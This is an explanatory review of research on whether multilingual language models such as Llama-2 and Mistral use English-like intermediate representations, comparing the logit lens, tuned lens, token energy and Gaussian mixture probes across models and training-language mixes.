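# English-Like Intermediate Representations in Multilingual Language Models

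## The question and the models it has been tested on

Most large language models learn from overwhelmingly English text, yet they can answer in French, Chinese or Estonian. Researchers have found that partway through computing a non-English answer, the internal state of such models often resembles the English version of that answer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known example. It studied Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, using a prompt that contains no English and calls for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". When the researchers decoded the middle layers of the smallest Llama-2 as if the computation ended there, they got "flower". At the final layer, the top candidate was "花", the correct Chinese word.

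A popular summary is that these models think in English and translate at the last moment. An Estonian news site said almost the same in 2023, before anyone had tested it. The observation behind the summary covers only one family of models, single-word answers and one decoding method. Whether the summary is true matters in practice because developers do much of their safety training in English, and that training might carry over to other languages if it acts on a representation they all share.

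### From prompt to next word

Llama-2 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are the words, word fragments and single characters in a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and covers languages unevenly. "Flower" and "花" each have their own token, but only one of the 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried has one. The other 98 each take several tokens.

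The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 the vector has 4,096 numbers, and in the 70-billion-parameter version 8,192 (parameters are the adjustable values that training sets). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the small version and 80 in the large one. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state; some papers say "latent". Each layer adds something to it:

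h(j) = h(j−1) + fⱼ(…)

Here h(j) is the hidden state after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from the previous layer's hidden states at this position and all earlier ones. Using earlier positions lets information about "fleur" reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, it has the same number of dimensions at every layer.

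After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities for the next token. Training tunes all the layers so that the last hidden state suits this step. It doesn't tune the middle hidden states to suit it, but they have the right length, so researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to them too. This method is called the logit lens, and it is how researchers found "flower". The language that the logit lens suggests is called the latent language, and it is an estimate that depends on the method.

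Because a language model continues text, researchers usually show it the task through examples, in a few-shot prompt. The prompt for "fleur" lists four French words with their Chinese translations ("vertu" and 德, "siège" and 座, "neige" and 雪, "montagne" and 山), then gives "fleur", the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The obvious continuation is 花. Wendler and colleagues picked Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could track the probabilities of both words from layer to layer. Otherwise they would have had to guess the language of each output token, which is often impossible because many tokens occur in several languages, such as "an" in English, French and German.

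### Three accounts of the middle layers

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, set out three hypotheses. First, the middle layers may work in a space centred on English, or on whichever language dominated the training text, so "fleur" should pass through something close to "flower" whatever the output language. Second, they may work in a language-neutral space, where the hidden state encodes the idea of a flower and is no nearer to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. Third, they may work in the language of the prompt, so French input keeps a French form until the late layers.

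Results from Llama-2 give little support to the idea that a model works in the language of its prompt, since in the translation task the word in the input language gets essentially no probability at any layer. The idea is harder to dismiss for other models, and whether a test is informative depends on the prompt. If a model has learned mostly from Japanese, a Japanese prompt can't show whether it works in its dominant language or in the language of the prompt, because both ideas predict Japanese. A French-to-Chinese translation prompt can distinguish the two, since neither of its languages is the dominant one.

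The distinction between English-centred and language-neutral is less clear, and partly a matter of definition. Schut and colleagues cite the Llama-2 result as evidence for a language-neutral space. Wendler and colleagues interpret their result to mean that the middle layers use a "concept space" that several languages share and that lies closer to English than to the others. They allow that English may still be a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". A shared space can be closer to English by any amount, and neither paper specifies how close it must be to count as English-centred.

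Schut and colleagues supply one workable test. They compute a steering vector, which pushes the output towards a topic when added to the hidden states, once from English sentences and once from sentences in the output language. If the space were neutral, the two vectors should work about equally well. The logit lens can't be used for a comparable check because it returns only tokens from the vocabulary and, as Wendler and colleagues point out, misses any part of a hidden state at right angles to the token vectors. It will decode even a state that mostly doesn't correspond to words as a word, and in a model trained on so much English, that word may well be English.

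### What counts as replication

In this report, replication means either running the same prompts and measure on a different model or testing the same claim with a different measure.

Wendler and colleagues also ran their Chinese prompts through Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI, and saw the same pattern, so a quirk of Llama-2 is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't rule out a flaw in the logit lens, which would mislead on Mistral just as it would on Llama. The steering test guards against that flaw, but it is harder to interpret when it disagrees with the logit lens, since the two measures may be tracking different properties of the same hidden state.

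Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, kept the logit lens and the general form of the prompts but built a new list of 166 words and changed the scoring. They score a word of several tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the correct earlier tokens as input, whereas Wendler and colleagues scored only the first token. Their results on Llama-2 agree with the earlier ones, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on the scoring method.

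Other models tested are also less independent than their different names imply. Swallow, a Japanese model in Zhong and colleagues' study, is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, so any English phase in Swallow could be inherited from Llama-2. Comparing the two is still useful for seeing how a change in the language mix of the training data affects weights that started out the same.

### The models and their training languages

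A model trained mostly on English cannot show whether its middle layers favour English itself or just the most common language in its training data. Telling these apart requires models trained on other mixes of languages, and developers seldom publish the mix. Meta did so for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the language of each document in the corpus as classified by fastText, accepting labels with confidence above 0.5. English made up 89.7% of documents, and another 8.38% had no identified language, some of them program code. Wendler and colleagues estimate that even Chinese, at 0.13% of two trillion tokens, amounts to 2.6 billion tokens. Since the shares count documents, this assumes that Chinese and English documents are about the same length.

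Zhong and colleagues sort models into three kinds. English-dominated models, such as Llama 2, were trained mostly on English text. Continued-pretraining models are English-dominated models trained further on text mainly in another language. Balanced models were trained from scratch on comparable amounts of two or more languages. The last five rows of the table below come from the appendix to Zhong and colleagues' paper.

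| Model | Main sizes (parameters) | Language shares of the pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | English 89.7%, German 0.17%, French 0.16%, Chinese 0.13%, unidentified 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | About 8% multilingual (figure for Llama 3) |
| Mistral, Mixtral | 7B, 8×22B | Undisclosed |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | "Primarily" English, share undisclosed |
| Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 | 3B, 4B, 32B and others | Undisclosed |
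| Aya 23 | 8B, 35B | 23 named languages, shares undisclosed |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Shares undisclosed, corpus public |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | In its multilingual web source, before thinning: Russian 13.3%, Chinese 12.7%, German 9.4% |
| Swallow | 13B | Llama 2, then added text: Japanese 90%, English 10% |
| LLM-jp-3 | 13B | Japanese 48.6%, English 45.8%, other 7.4% |
| Baichuan2 | 13B | English and Chinese, shares undisclosed |
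| Lucie | 7B | English 33.3%, French 32.1%, other 34.6% |
| Jais | 6.7B | English 59.0%, Arabic 29.4%, other 11.6% |

The Llama 3 figure in the table comes from *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which also describes the Mistral family as covering five European languages in unknown proportions. The LLM-jp-3 shares add up to 101.8%, so at least one of them is wrong. Jais is called "balanced", but its training data has twice as much English as Arabic. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented multilingual model, lists language shares for FineWeb-2, a web corpus of languages other than English. The developers then kept only the best tenth or third of the documents in the 20 languages with the most data, so the published percentages overstate what Russian or German contributed relative to smaller languages.

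Outside researchers have estimated the language mix of training data that developers do not disclose. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens from an empty prompt and identified the language of each sequence, assuming that this output has the same language mix as the training data. They estimate 92.3% English for Llama 3.1, which is consistent with the 8% above. For the Chinese company Alibaba's models, they estimate 77.7% English and 16.2% Chinese for Qwen 2.5, and 73.4% and 22.8% for Qwen 3. The Qwen models therefore also appear to be English-dominated, though much less so than Llama. English makes up 43% of their sample of Common Crawl, the public web archive.

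These estimates are better for ranking languages by share than for measuring the shares. Takase and Honda checked the method against Meta's published figures for Llama 2 and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, but a rank correlation can't show whether a share is 60% or 75%. They also mostly used the small versions of each family. The estimates can be far off. For LLM-jp-3, they estimate 63.4% English and 36.4% Japanese from the 1.8B version, while Zhong and colleagues list slightly more Japanese than English for the 13B version. The two sources therefore disagree on whether the model is balanced, and the published shares seem the safer guide.

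### Was Gemma 2 trained on one language?

Schut and colleagues compare four models, which they list as trained on 23 languages (Aya 23), 8 (Llama 3.1), 5 (Mixtral) and 1 (Gemma 2). They mark Gemma 2 as not trained on French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. But Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024), in *Gemma 2*, describes 13 trillion tokens of "primarily-English data" for the 27B model and adds that the models "are not trained specifically for state-of-the-art multilingual capabilities". The paper does not give the share of the data that is in English. Even if only 0.1% of those tokens were in other languages, that would be 13 billion tokens, five times the Chinese text that Wendler and colleagues estimate for Llama 2.

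The label may have started as a mistake. For Gemma 2, Schut and colleagues' table cites *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024), which covers an earlier Gemma and also describes that model's data as "primarily English". The English-only part of Gemma 2's training was the later fine-tuning, in which Google used only English prompts, responses and preference labels.

Other evidence about Gemma 2's pretraining text varies in strength. Its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens comes from Google's Gemini models, and Google says it is designed for a large number of languages. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which uses a tokenizer to infer the mix of text it was built from, estimates that the Gemma tokenizer's source text was 45.7% English and 28.4% other languages. But that text may have been Gemini's, and Gemma 2 could have learned from a quite different mix. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report*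 (2025) offers stronger evidence: it says the next generation "increase[d] the amount of multilingual data", which implies that Gemma 2's pretraining text already included some.

The count of 8 for Llama 3.1 has a similar problem. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Meta trained Llama 3 on many languages and tuned it for eight, not including Chinese. Yet 2.6% of the sequences that Takase and Honda sampled from Llama 3.1 were Chinese, more than French and German combined. Schut and colleagues mark Mandarin as a language that Llama 3.1 was not trained on.

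They use the counts to suggest why Gemma 2 passes the most words through English and Aya 23 the fewest. Aya 23 is probably the most multilingual of the four models. The order of the other three is unknown, because nobody outside Google and Mistral AI knows whether Gemma 2 or Mixtral was trained on more non-English text than Llama 3.1.

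## The English phase in Llama-2 and Mistral

Llama 2 is the easiest place to start because Meta published the language shares of its training data, which is mostly English. "Do Llamas Work in English?" (Wendler et al.) came out in February 2024 and won an Outstanding Paper Award that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Later researchers have reused its prompts and its way of scoring languages. It is an early study of models from 2023, and results on some newer models differ.

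### The logit lens as a formula

The method predates the question about English. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and called it a lens. The probability it assigns to token t after layer j is

p(t, layer j) = exp(uₜ · h(j)) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h(j))

Here uₜ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and h(j) is the hidden state after layer j. Before this step, the model rescales h(j) to a fixed length, the square root of its dimension (about 90.5 in the 70B model). The dot product uₜ · h(j) is larger when the two vectors point in more similar directions. The sum in the denominator runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

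As nostalgebraist points out, a model could compute the same outputs while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then return nonsense. Two things make this unlikely. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong in understandable ways. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early layer favoured "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive".

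The logit lens also failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023). Wendler and colleagues still preferred it to the tuned lens, which is trained to reproduce the model's final, non-English output and so could remove the English phase they were looking for.

### Three tasks and four word lists

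Each prompt stops where the next word is obvious. The translation prompt is the one that ends with "fleur". The repetition prompt has the same layout, but both halves of each line are in the same language, so it shows four Chinese words, each written twice, and the model has to copy a fifth. The third task is a cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. For example, one sentence describes something people use to play soccer and basketball, and the answer is "ball". GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL and put two solved examples before each question.

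Translating a word or filling a gap takes some understanding of meaning, whereas a model could copy a word without knowing what it means. An English phase would therefore be harder to explain in the repetition task than in the other two.

Wendler and colleagues found 139 words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. They translated these into German, French and Russian with DeepL, giving it the cloze sentence as context so that it would choose the right sense of an ambiguous word. They then dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart, such as French "photographier", which starts with "photo" as "photograph" does. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Only 45 of the German words, 31 of the French and 15 of the Russian are single tokens, so they treat Chinese as the cleanest case.

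The probability of a language is the probability of its version of the correct word. For a word w in language ℓ it is

P(ℓ) = Σ P(next token = t), summed over every token t that can begin w

A Chinese word's probability is nearly always that of one token plus that of the token for the first byte of the character's encoding, which Llama-2 can use as an alternative spelling. For "flower", the sum includes "flower" itself and shorter beginnings such as "f", "fl" and "flow", each with and without a leading space. The researchers dropped words with shared beginnings because the same token would have counted for both languages. Counting these beginnings also gives English a small advantage, because "f" and "fl" begin many other English words.

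The English and Chinese probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so English can rise without Chinese falling. In the early layers both are close to zero because nearly all the probability lies on unrelated tokens.

### What happens from layer to layer

The researchers ran all three sizes of Llama-2, including a 13B version with 40 layers, and averaged the probabilities at the last position of the prompt. For translation into Chinese, they pooled 353 prompts with German, French or Russian source words.

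On translation and cloze prompts, all three sizes of Llama-2 show the same sequence. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one gets any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rises sharply and then declines. The probability of the Chinese word grows slowly at first, overtakes that of the English word, and rises steeply in the last five layers. The shift to English comes about halfway through each model, even though the 70B model has two and a half times as many layers as the 7B.

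The results for German, French and Russian also move from noise to English and then to the target language. The exception among the main languages is the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of Chinese rises together with that of English or faster. In the other languages, English comes first even when the model only has to copy a word, although the effect is weaker than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to understand the prompt to recognise that the task is copying, and that it does so in a space close to English.

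They also suggest that the detour shrinks when a language has single tokens for its words, as Chinese does here. Their Estonian test, which they ran only on the 7B model, fits this suggestion poorly. Almost none of its Estonian words are single tokens, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtakes English in the middle layers, much as Chinese does.

Llama-2 handles Estonian poorly, but its translation results show the same pattern. It succeeds less often than in the main languages, yet the middle layers still favour the correct English word, and Estonian becomes more probable only at the end. In the cloze task, the 7B model never gets the Estonian word right at the last layer, although the Estonian probability is slightly above zero in the middle layers, where the lens mostly decodes English. The researchers think the score might improve if they accepted synonyms or had people write the sentences,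 so the zero may be due as much to the test as to the model.

Wendler and colleagues then asked whether the middle layers favour English in general or only the one correct English word. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as −log P(token), where P is the logit-lens probability, and plotted hidden states and tokens together in two dimensions so that these distances were roughly preserved. For German-to-Chinese translation in the 70B model, the English tokens form one cluster and the Chinese tokens another. Hidden states pass through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one, which suggests that the middle layers favour English words as a group. But the plot uses the same logit-lens probabilities as the curves, so it isn't independent evidence.

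### Token energy and the three phases

Besides these probabilities, the researchers studied the hidden states directly as points in space, mainly for translation into Chinese in the 70B model.

The logit lens misses any part of a hidden state that is orthogonal to all the token vectors, the rows of the unembedding matrix. In Llama-2, no nonzero part is orthogonal to all of them, because together they span all 8,192 dimensions. But the token vectors vary much more along some directions than others. The 25% of directions with the most variance account for half of the total, and the top 54% account for 80%. So a hidden state can hold a lot of information in directions that hardly affect the next token.

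Token energy is a measure of how much of the hidden state does affect it:

E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] ÷ [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² ]

The vocabulary has v = 32,000 tokens. Û is the unembedding matrix with each row scaled to length 1, and the double bars with the small 2 denote the sum of the squared entries.

The first bracket is the mean squared cosine between the hidden state h and the token vectors. Multiplying Û by h gives one number per token, equal to the length of h times the cosine of the angle between h and that token's vector. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Squaring these numbers, adding them and dividing by ‖h‖² gives the sum of the squared cosines, and dividing by v gives their mean.

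The second bracket is the mean squared cosine between two tokens. ÛÛᵀ is a table with 32,000 rows and 32,000 columns that holds the cosine between every pair of token vectors, and the bracket adds up the squares of its entries and divides by v². After the first bracket is divided by the second, a value of 1 means that a hidden state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is, and a value of 0 means that it is at right angles to all of them. Because the cosines are squared, pointing away from a token counts as much as pointing towards it. Token energy can't distinguish English from Chinese, since it averages over the whole vocabulary.

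The other measure is entropy, which describes how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. An even spread over all 32,000 tokens gives just under 15 bits, and an even choice between two tokens gives 1 bit. The two measures, together with the language probabilities, divide the 70B model into three phases.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
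| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

These percentages are values of E, while the formula gives E², so an energy of 20% means that the mean squared cosine between the hidden state and the token vectors is 4% of the value for pairs of token vectors, and 30% means 9%. Even in the last layers, most of the hidden state lies in directions that matter little for the next word.

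In the middle phase, the lens can give a confident answer (low entropy) even though the hidden state is far from most tokens (low token energy), because the lengths of the vectors turn small differences in cosine into large differences in score. Hidden states have a length of about 90.5 and token vectors about 1.52, so each score is roughly 138 times a cosine. If the hidden state's cosine with "flower" is 0.05 higher than with another token, the score for "flower" is 6.9 higher, and the lens gives it nearly a thousand times the probability.

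*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also divides the computation into three phases, using other geometric measures and without looking at languages. The logit lens picks the final token only about 1% of the time in the first phase and 30–50% of the time in the last. These figures fit the order of phases that Wendler and colleagues found, but the boundaries don't seem to match. The first phase in the 2026 paper ends at a depth that grows only slowly as models get more layers, whereas the English rise in Llama-2 comes near the middle at every model size. A different lens in the 2026 paper can also recover the final token, as one of several candidates, during the first phase. Early layers in Llama-2 that the logit lens can't decode may therefore already hold some information about the next word.

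### Concepts with an English bias

Wendler and colleagues propose a function for each phase. In the first, the layers work out what the current token means in context, for example by joining the fragments of a split word. In the second, the hidden state holds a concept along with other information, such as the context and the target language. In the third, the layers turn the concept into a word of the target language and discard information not needed to predict the next token, which raises the token energy.

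On this account, English words rank highest in the middle layers because their vectors lie closer to the concepts, not because the model translates into English and back. The researchers attribute this closeness to the amount of English in the training text.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this could work. The first number measures how strongly a vector expresses the concept of a flower. The second represents language, with positive values for English and negative ones for Chinese. Suppose the token "flower" is (1.2, 1) and "花" is (0.8, −1), so the English word has the stronger link to the concept. A hidden state of (3, 0) expresses the concept strongly but favors neither language. Its score for "flower" is 3 × 1.2 + 0 × 1 = 3.6, and its score for "花" is 3 × 0.8 + 0 × (−1) = 2.4. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the difference of 1.2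 makes "flower" e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely as "花".

| Hidden state | Score for "flower" | Score for "花" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.6 | 2.4 | English 3.3 times likelier |
| (3, −0.6) | 3.0 | 3.0 | Equal |
| (3, −1) | 2.6 | 3.4 | Chinese 2.2 times likelier |
| (3, 1) | 4.6 | 1.4 | English 24.5 times likelier |

A late layer that moves the hidden state to (3, −1) makes the Chinese word score highest and leaves the concept value unchanged. At an intermediate language value of −0.3, the hidden state already leans towards Chinese, but the logit lens would still return "flower". The last row is a hidden state that really is English, and the logit lens gives it the same top word as the neutral one. In this example the size of the top word's lead separates the two cases, but only because the token vectors are known in advance to have this simple form. In the real model nobody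 knows which directions represent concept and language.

A third number can represent everything else the model stores. Suppose it is 0 for both tokens and 10 for the hidden state, giving (3, 0, 10). The two scores don't change, because the third number is multiplied by zero, so English is still 3.3 times as likely. But the token energy, which is 99% for (3, 0), drops to 28%. If a later layer removes the third number, the energy returns to 99%. The example leaves out the rescaling to a fixed length, which would shrink the other two numbers but not change the energy values.

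Wendler and colleagues draw a similar picture in three dimensions, in which hidden states move on the surface of a sphere. The tokens lie along the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other. A hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to all the tokens. It first turns towards the concept and then moves along the equator to the Chinese side.

Their evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't exclude the translation account. Low token energy in the middle layers shows that the hidden state contains much more than a next word, but that would also be true if the model had translated "fleur" to "flower" and kept the context and the target language alongside it. The paper explains the curves by proposing that English tokens lie closer to concepts, but it doesn't measure this separately. The researchers say they have limited understanding of how the concept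 space is structured. Testing whether meaning and language are separate parts of the hidden state requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces hidden states and checks how the output changes.

The phrase "thinks in English" is misleading in one respect whichever account is right, because even in the middle layers of Llama-2, the English word is only the most accessible part of a vector that mostly encodes other information. On the concept account, an English bias might appear as a preference for English shades of meaning, even where no English word is involved. Wendler and colleagues leave this question to future work and mention psychology experiments on how emotional associations differ between languages.

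### Mistral-7B and later repeats

The first evidence for the pattern beyond Llama is in an appendix that the researchers added after comments from peer reviewers. They ran Mistral-7B on the Chinese versions of all three tasks and plotted the language probabilities and token energy for each layer. They describe the results as consistent with those for Llama-2 and "pointing at the universality of our findings". In their limitations section, they more cautiously describe initial evidence that Mistral-7B "behaves identically".

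The careful wording suits the evidence better. The appendix covers one additional model at one size and in one language, the same language that gave the unusual repetition result in Llama-2. Researchers generally treat Mistral-7B as English-dominated, so the result can't show what happens in a model trained on less English.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, tested Mistral-7B on a task closer to ordinary use. The model labelled Amazon product reviews in Chinese, Japanese or Russian as positive or negative, answering in the language of the review. In all three languages, the English label became decodable with the lens at earlier layers than the target-language label. The wrong English label got almost no probability, so the middle layers had already reached the right answer when it was decodable only in English. This extends the finding from single words to whole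 reviews, although the answer is still one of two very common words.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions translated from Swahili and Hindi into English, without any answers. The English phase then grew larger, and accuracy on the task improved in many languages. They interpret this as the model making better use of English for its reasoning. But training a model to write English could also simply raise the probability of English words at every layer, and the logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations. They found no English phase in Qwen1.5, which was trained on a good deal of Chinese as well as English.

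Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), also at EPFL, repeated the controlled tests on Llama-2-7B in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. They used translation prompts in which neither language was English and summed the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin each answer, as Wendler and colleagues had. English still had a relatively high probability through the layers. This makes an error in the original experiment unlikely, though both experiments used the same lens. Bayazit and colleagues found less English when they applied other probes to the hidden states of several models.

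## How the answer depends on the probe

The evidence for an English phase in Llama-2 comes from one probe, the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues applied three probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and up to 27 languages, and got different results. With the logit lens, they found a lot of English in the later layers of several models. They usually found less with a probe that compares hidden states with one another and doesn't use the vocabulary. Most of the 12 models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they include the much smaller GPT-2 and the larger Mistral-Nemo.

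### The tuned lens and how it can erase English

The logit lens assumes that hidden states in the middle layers use the same coordinates as those in the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed, drops this assumption and learns a correction for each layer:

p(layer j) = softmax(U · norm(Aⱼ · h(j) + bⱼ))

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it. The matrix Aⱼ and the vector bⱼ are the correction, which is trained to bring the output at layer j as close as possible to the model's final output. If Aⱼ changes nothing and bⱼ is zero, the formula is the same as the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues trained their corrections on web text balanced across 27 languages.

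Because the correction is trained to match the final output, it can learn to make the same changes as the late layers. In the earlier invented example, the token "flower" was (1.2, 1), "花" was (0.8, −1), and the logit lens decoded the hidden state (3, 0) as "flower". Suppose the hidden state also has a third number for the language the answer should be in, −1 for Chinese and 1 for English, and both tokens have a 0 there. For a Chinese answer, the middle layers hold (3, 0, −1) and the late layers turn it into (3, −1, −1). For an English answer, the late layers turn (3, 0, 1) into (3, 1, 1).

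A correction that adds the third number to the second predicts both results exactly, so training would favour it. Applied to the middle layers of the Chinese case, it gives (3, −1, −1), and "花" now scores 3.4 against 2.6 for "flower". English no longer leads, although the hidden state is the same.

On open-ended prompts, Bayazit and colleagues found that the tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the prompt and left little for any other language. They think the lens may partly collapse the middle layers' evidence into the final language, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. But the same shift would appear if the English were an artefact of mismatched coordinates that the lens corrected.

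*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, makes the first explanation more plausible. Gurnee and colleagues tried several lenses on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, one prompt asks for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", so the model has to get to "spider" before it can answer 8. They report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on such prompts. The model did use the intermediate step, because replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to 6.

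### The mixture model

The third probe, from Shani and Basirat's *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), doesn't use the vocabulary. They studied two multilingual models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion). They ran the same 100 sentences in nine languages through each model and collected the hidden states at every layer. Then they reduced the dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 98% of the variance.

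In this smaller space they described the hidden states of each language by a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and a spread Σ. Together the nine clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. For a new hidden state h, the probability of language ℓ is

q(ℓ) = N(h; μ(ℓ), Σ(ℓ)) / Σₘ N(h; μ(m), Σ(m))

N is the height of a language's cloud at the point h, and the denominator sums over all the languages m. If there is only one direction, the clouds are equally wide, and h lies one standard deviation from the French centre and two from the English one, then French is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as English.

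In the middle layers of both models (3 to 14 in mGPT, 5 to 18 in BLOOM), the probe gave each language a probability of around 0.1 on text in the other languages. Hindi received somewhat more, and in the first and last layers the figure was close to zero. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models build a shared space and don't translate into one dominant language. However, an even split among nine languages would be 0.11 each, so a probe that could hardly distinguish the languages at those layers would give a similar result. Some information about language remained, since the most likely cloud was the right one for between 41% and 93% of tokens, depending on the language and model.

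The tokens most firmly assigned to a foreign language were mainly punctuation and proper names. Among English and French nouns, the most firmly assigned tokens were mostly words that look alike in both languages, such as "club". This pattern is better evidence against hidden translation, which should also affect ordinary words.

Bayazit and colleagues fitted the same kind of model with at most 100 prompts per language, and simplified it by treating the directions as independent. Under that assumption, small differences multiply across directions. If each of 50 directions makes French only 1.2 times as likely, together they make it about 9,000 times as likely. A confident result can therefore come from many slight differences between languages.

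The mixture model also has a bias towards the language of the prompt, because each of its clouds consists of hidden states from prompts in one language. If a language model translated everything into English but kept a faint trace of the original language, the hidden states of its French prompts would still lie closer to those of other French prompts than to those of English ones. The mixture model would return "French" because of the trace, while the logit lens would return "English" because of the translation.

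### Four measures and a worked case

Each probe assigns every candidate language a probability q(ℓ), and the probabilities add up to 1. Bayazit and colleagues compare the probes with four measures:

- Entropy, −Σ q(ℓ) log q(ℓ), is high when the probability is spread over many languages. It differs from the entropy in the earlier account of Llama-2, which ran over the whole vocabulary.
- Dominance is the probability of the top language.
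- Pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the top language differs from the language of the task.
- Agreement is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

Take an invented French prompt with three candidate languages:

| | Logit lens | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.30 bits |
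| Dominance | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Pivot | Yes, to English | No |

The two probes disagree on this prompt, so it counts as 0 towards agreement. Entropy and dominance hardly differ between the columns, and neither would show that the top languages are different. The pivot rate does depend on which language is on top, but it ignores the size of the lead. With English at 0.41 and French at 0.39, the logit lens would still count a full pivot, and a tiny change would undo it. For their study of training, Bayazit and colleagues therefore counted only confident pivots, where the wrong language has a probability of at least 0.6, which would exclude the pivot in the table.

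### What the probes find in each model

Only decoding was possible in the controlled tests, which use known answers as Wendler and colleagues did. The translation test had 16,146 prompts in nine languages. English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, where the target language also rose earlier. Copying gave sharper results than filling gaps in a sentence, which left more languages in competition.

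Open-ended text has no list of right answers. Bayazit and colleagues used sentences from news and Wikipedia and questions from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. They took hidden states from the middle of each prompt, used the lens to generate short continuations from them, and identified the language of each continuation with GlotLID, a language classifier. The logit lens produced considerably more English than in the controlled tests. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that English words remain easy to reach when the model isn't restricted to known translations. But the classifier also labels continuations from layers where the lens doesn't work well, and they report that the output was hard to interpret for some models.

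The mixture model gave more probability to the prompt's language and less to English than the logit lens did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The gap was widest in models like Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still returned a lot of English while the mixture model already favoured the prompt's language.

| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | Decoding | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
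| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Strong English competitor in translation | Pivots to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | Some confident pivots | High dominance in nearly all layers |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Weaker English than in Llama-2 | Marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9% | Strong English on open-ended prompts | Prompt's language already ahead |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Little English | Pivots almost all to languages other than English |

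In Aya-23, which was trained on 23 languages, the mixture model also shows a phase closer to English, even though it doesn't go through the vocabulary. This is some evidence against the idea that English shows up only because the logit lens does. In Apertus, both probes assign little probability to English on average, but on some prompts the mixture model assigns more probability to a third language than to the prompt's language.

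The probes also differ in the layers at which their results change. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, dominance under the mixture model drops sharply in the first layers and recovers from the middle layers onwards. In Apertus, it stays low until the late layers. Decoding results generally change only in the later layers. These curves kept their shape across subject areas and sets of languages, although increasing the number of candidate languages from 9 to 21 lowered dominance and raised the pivot rate, because the same total probability is split among more candidates.

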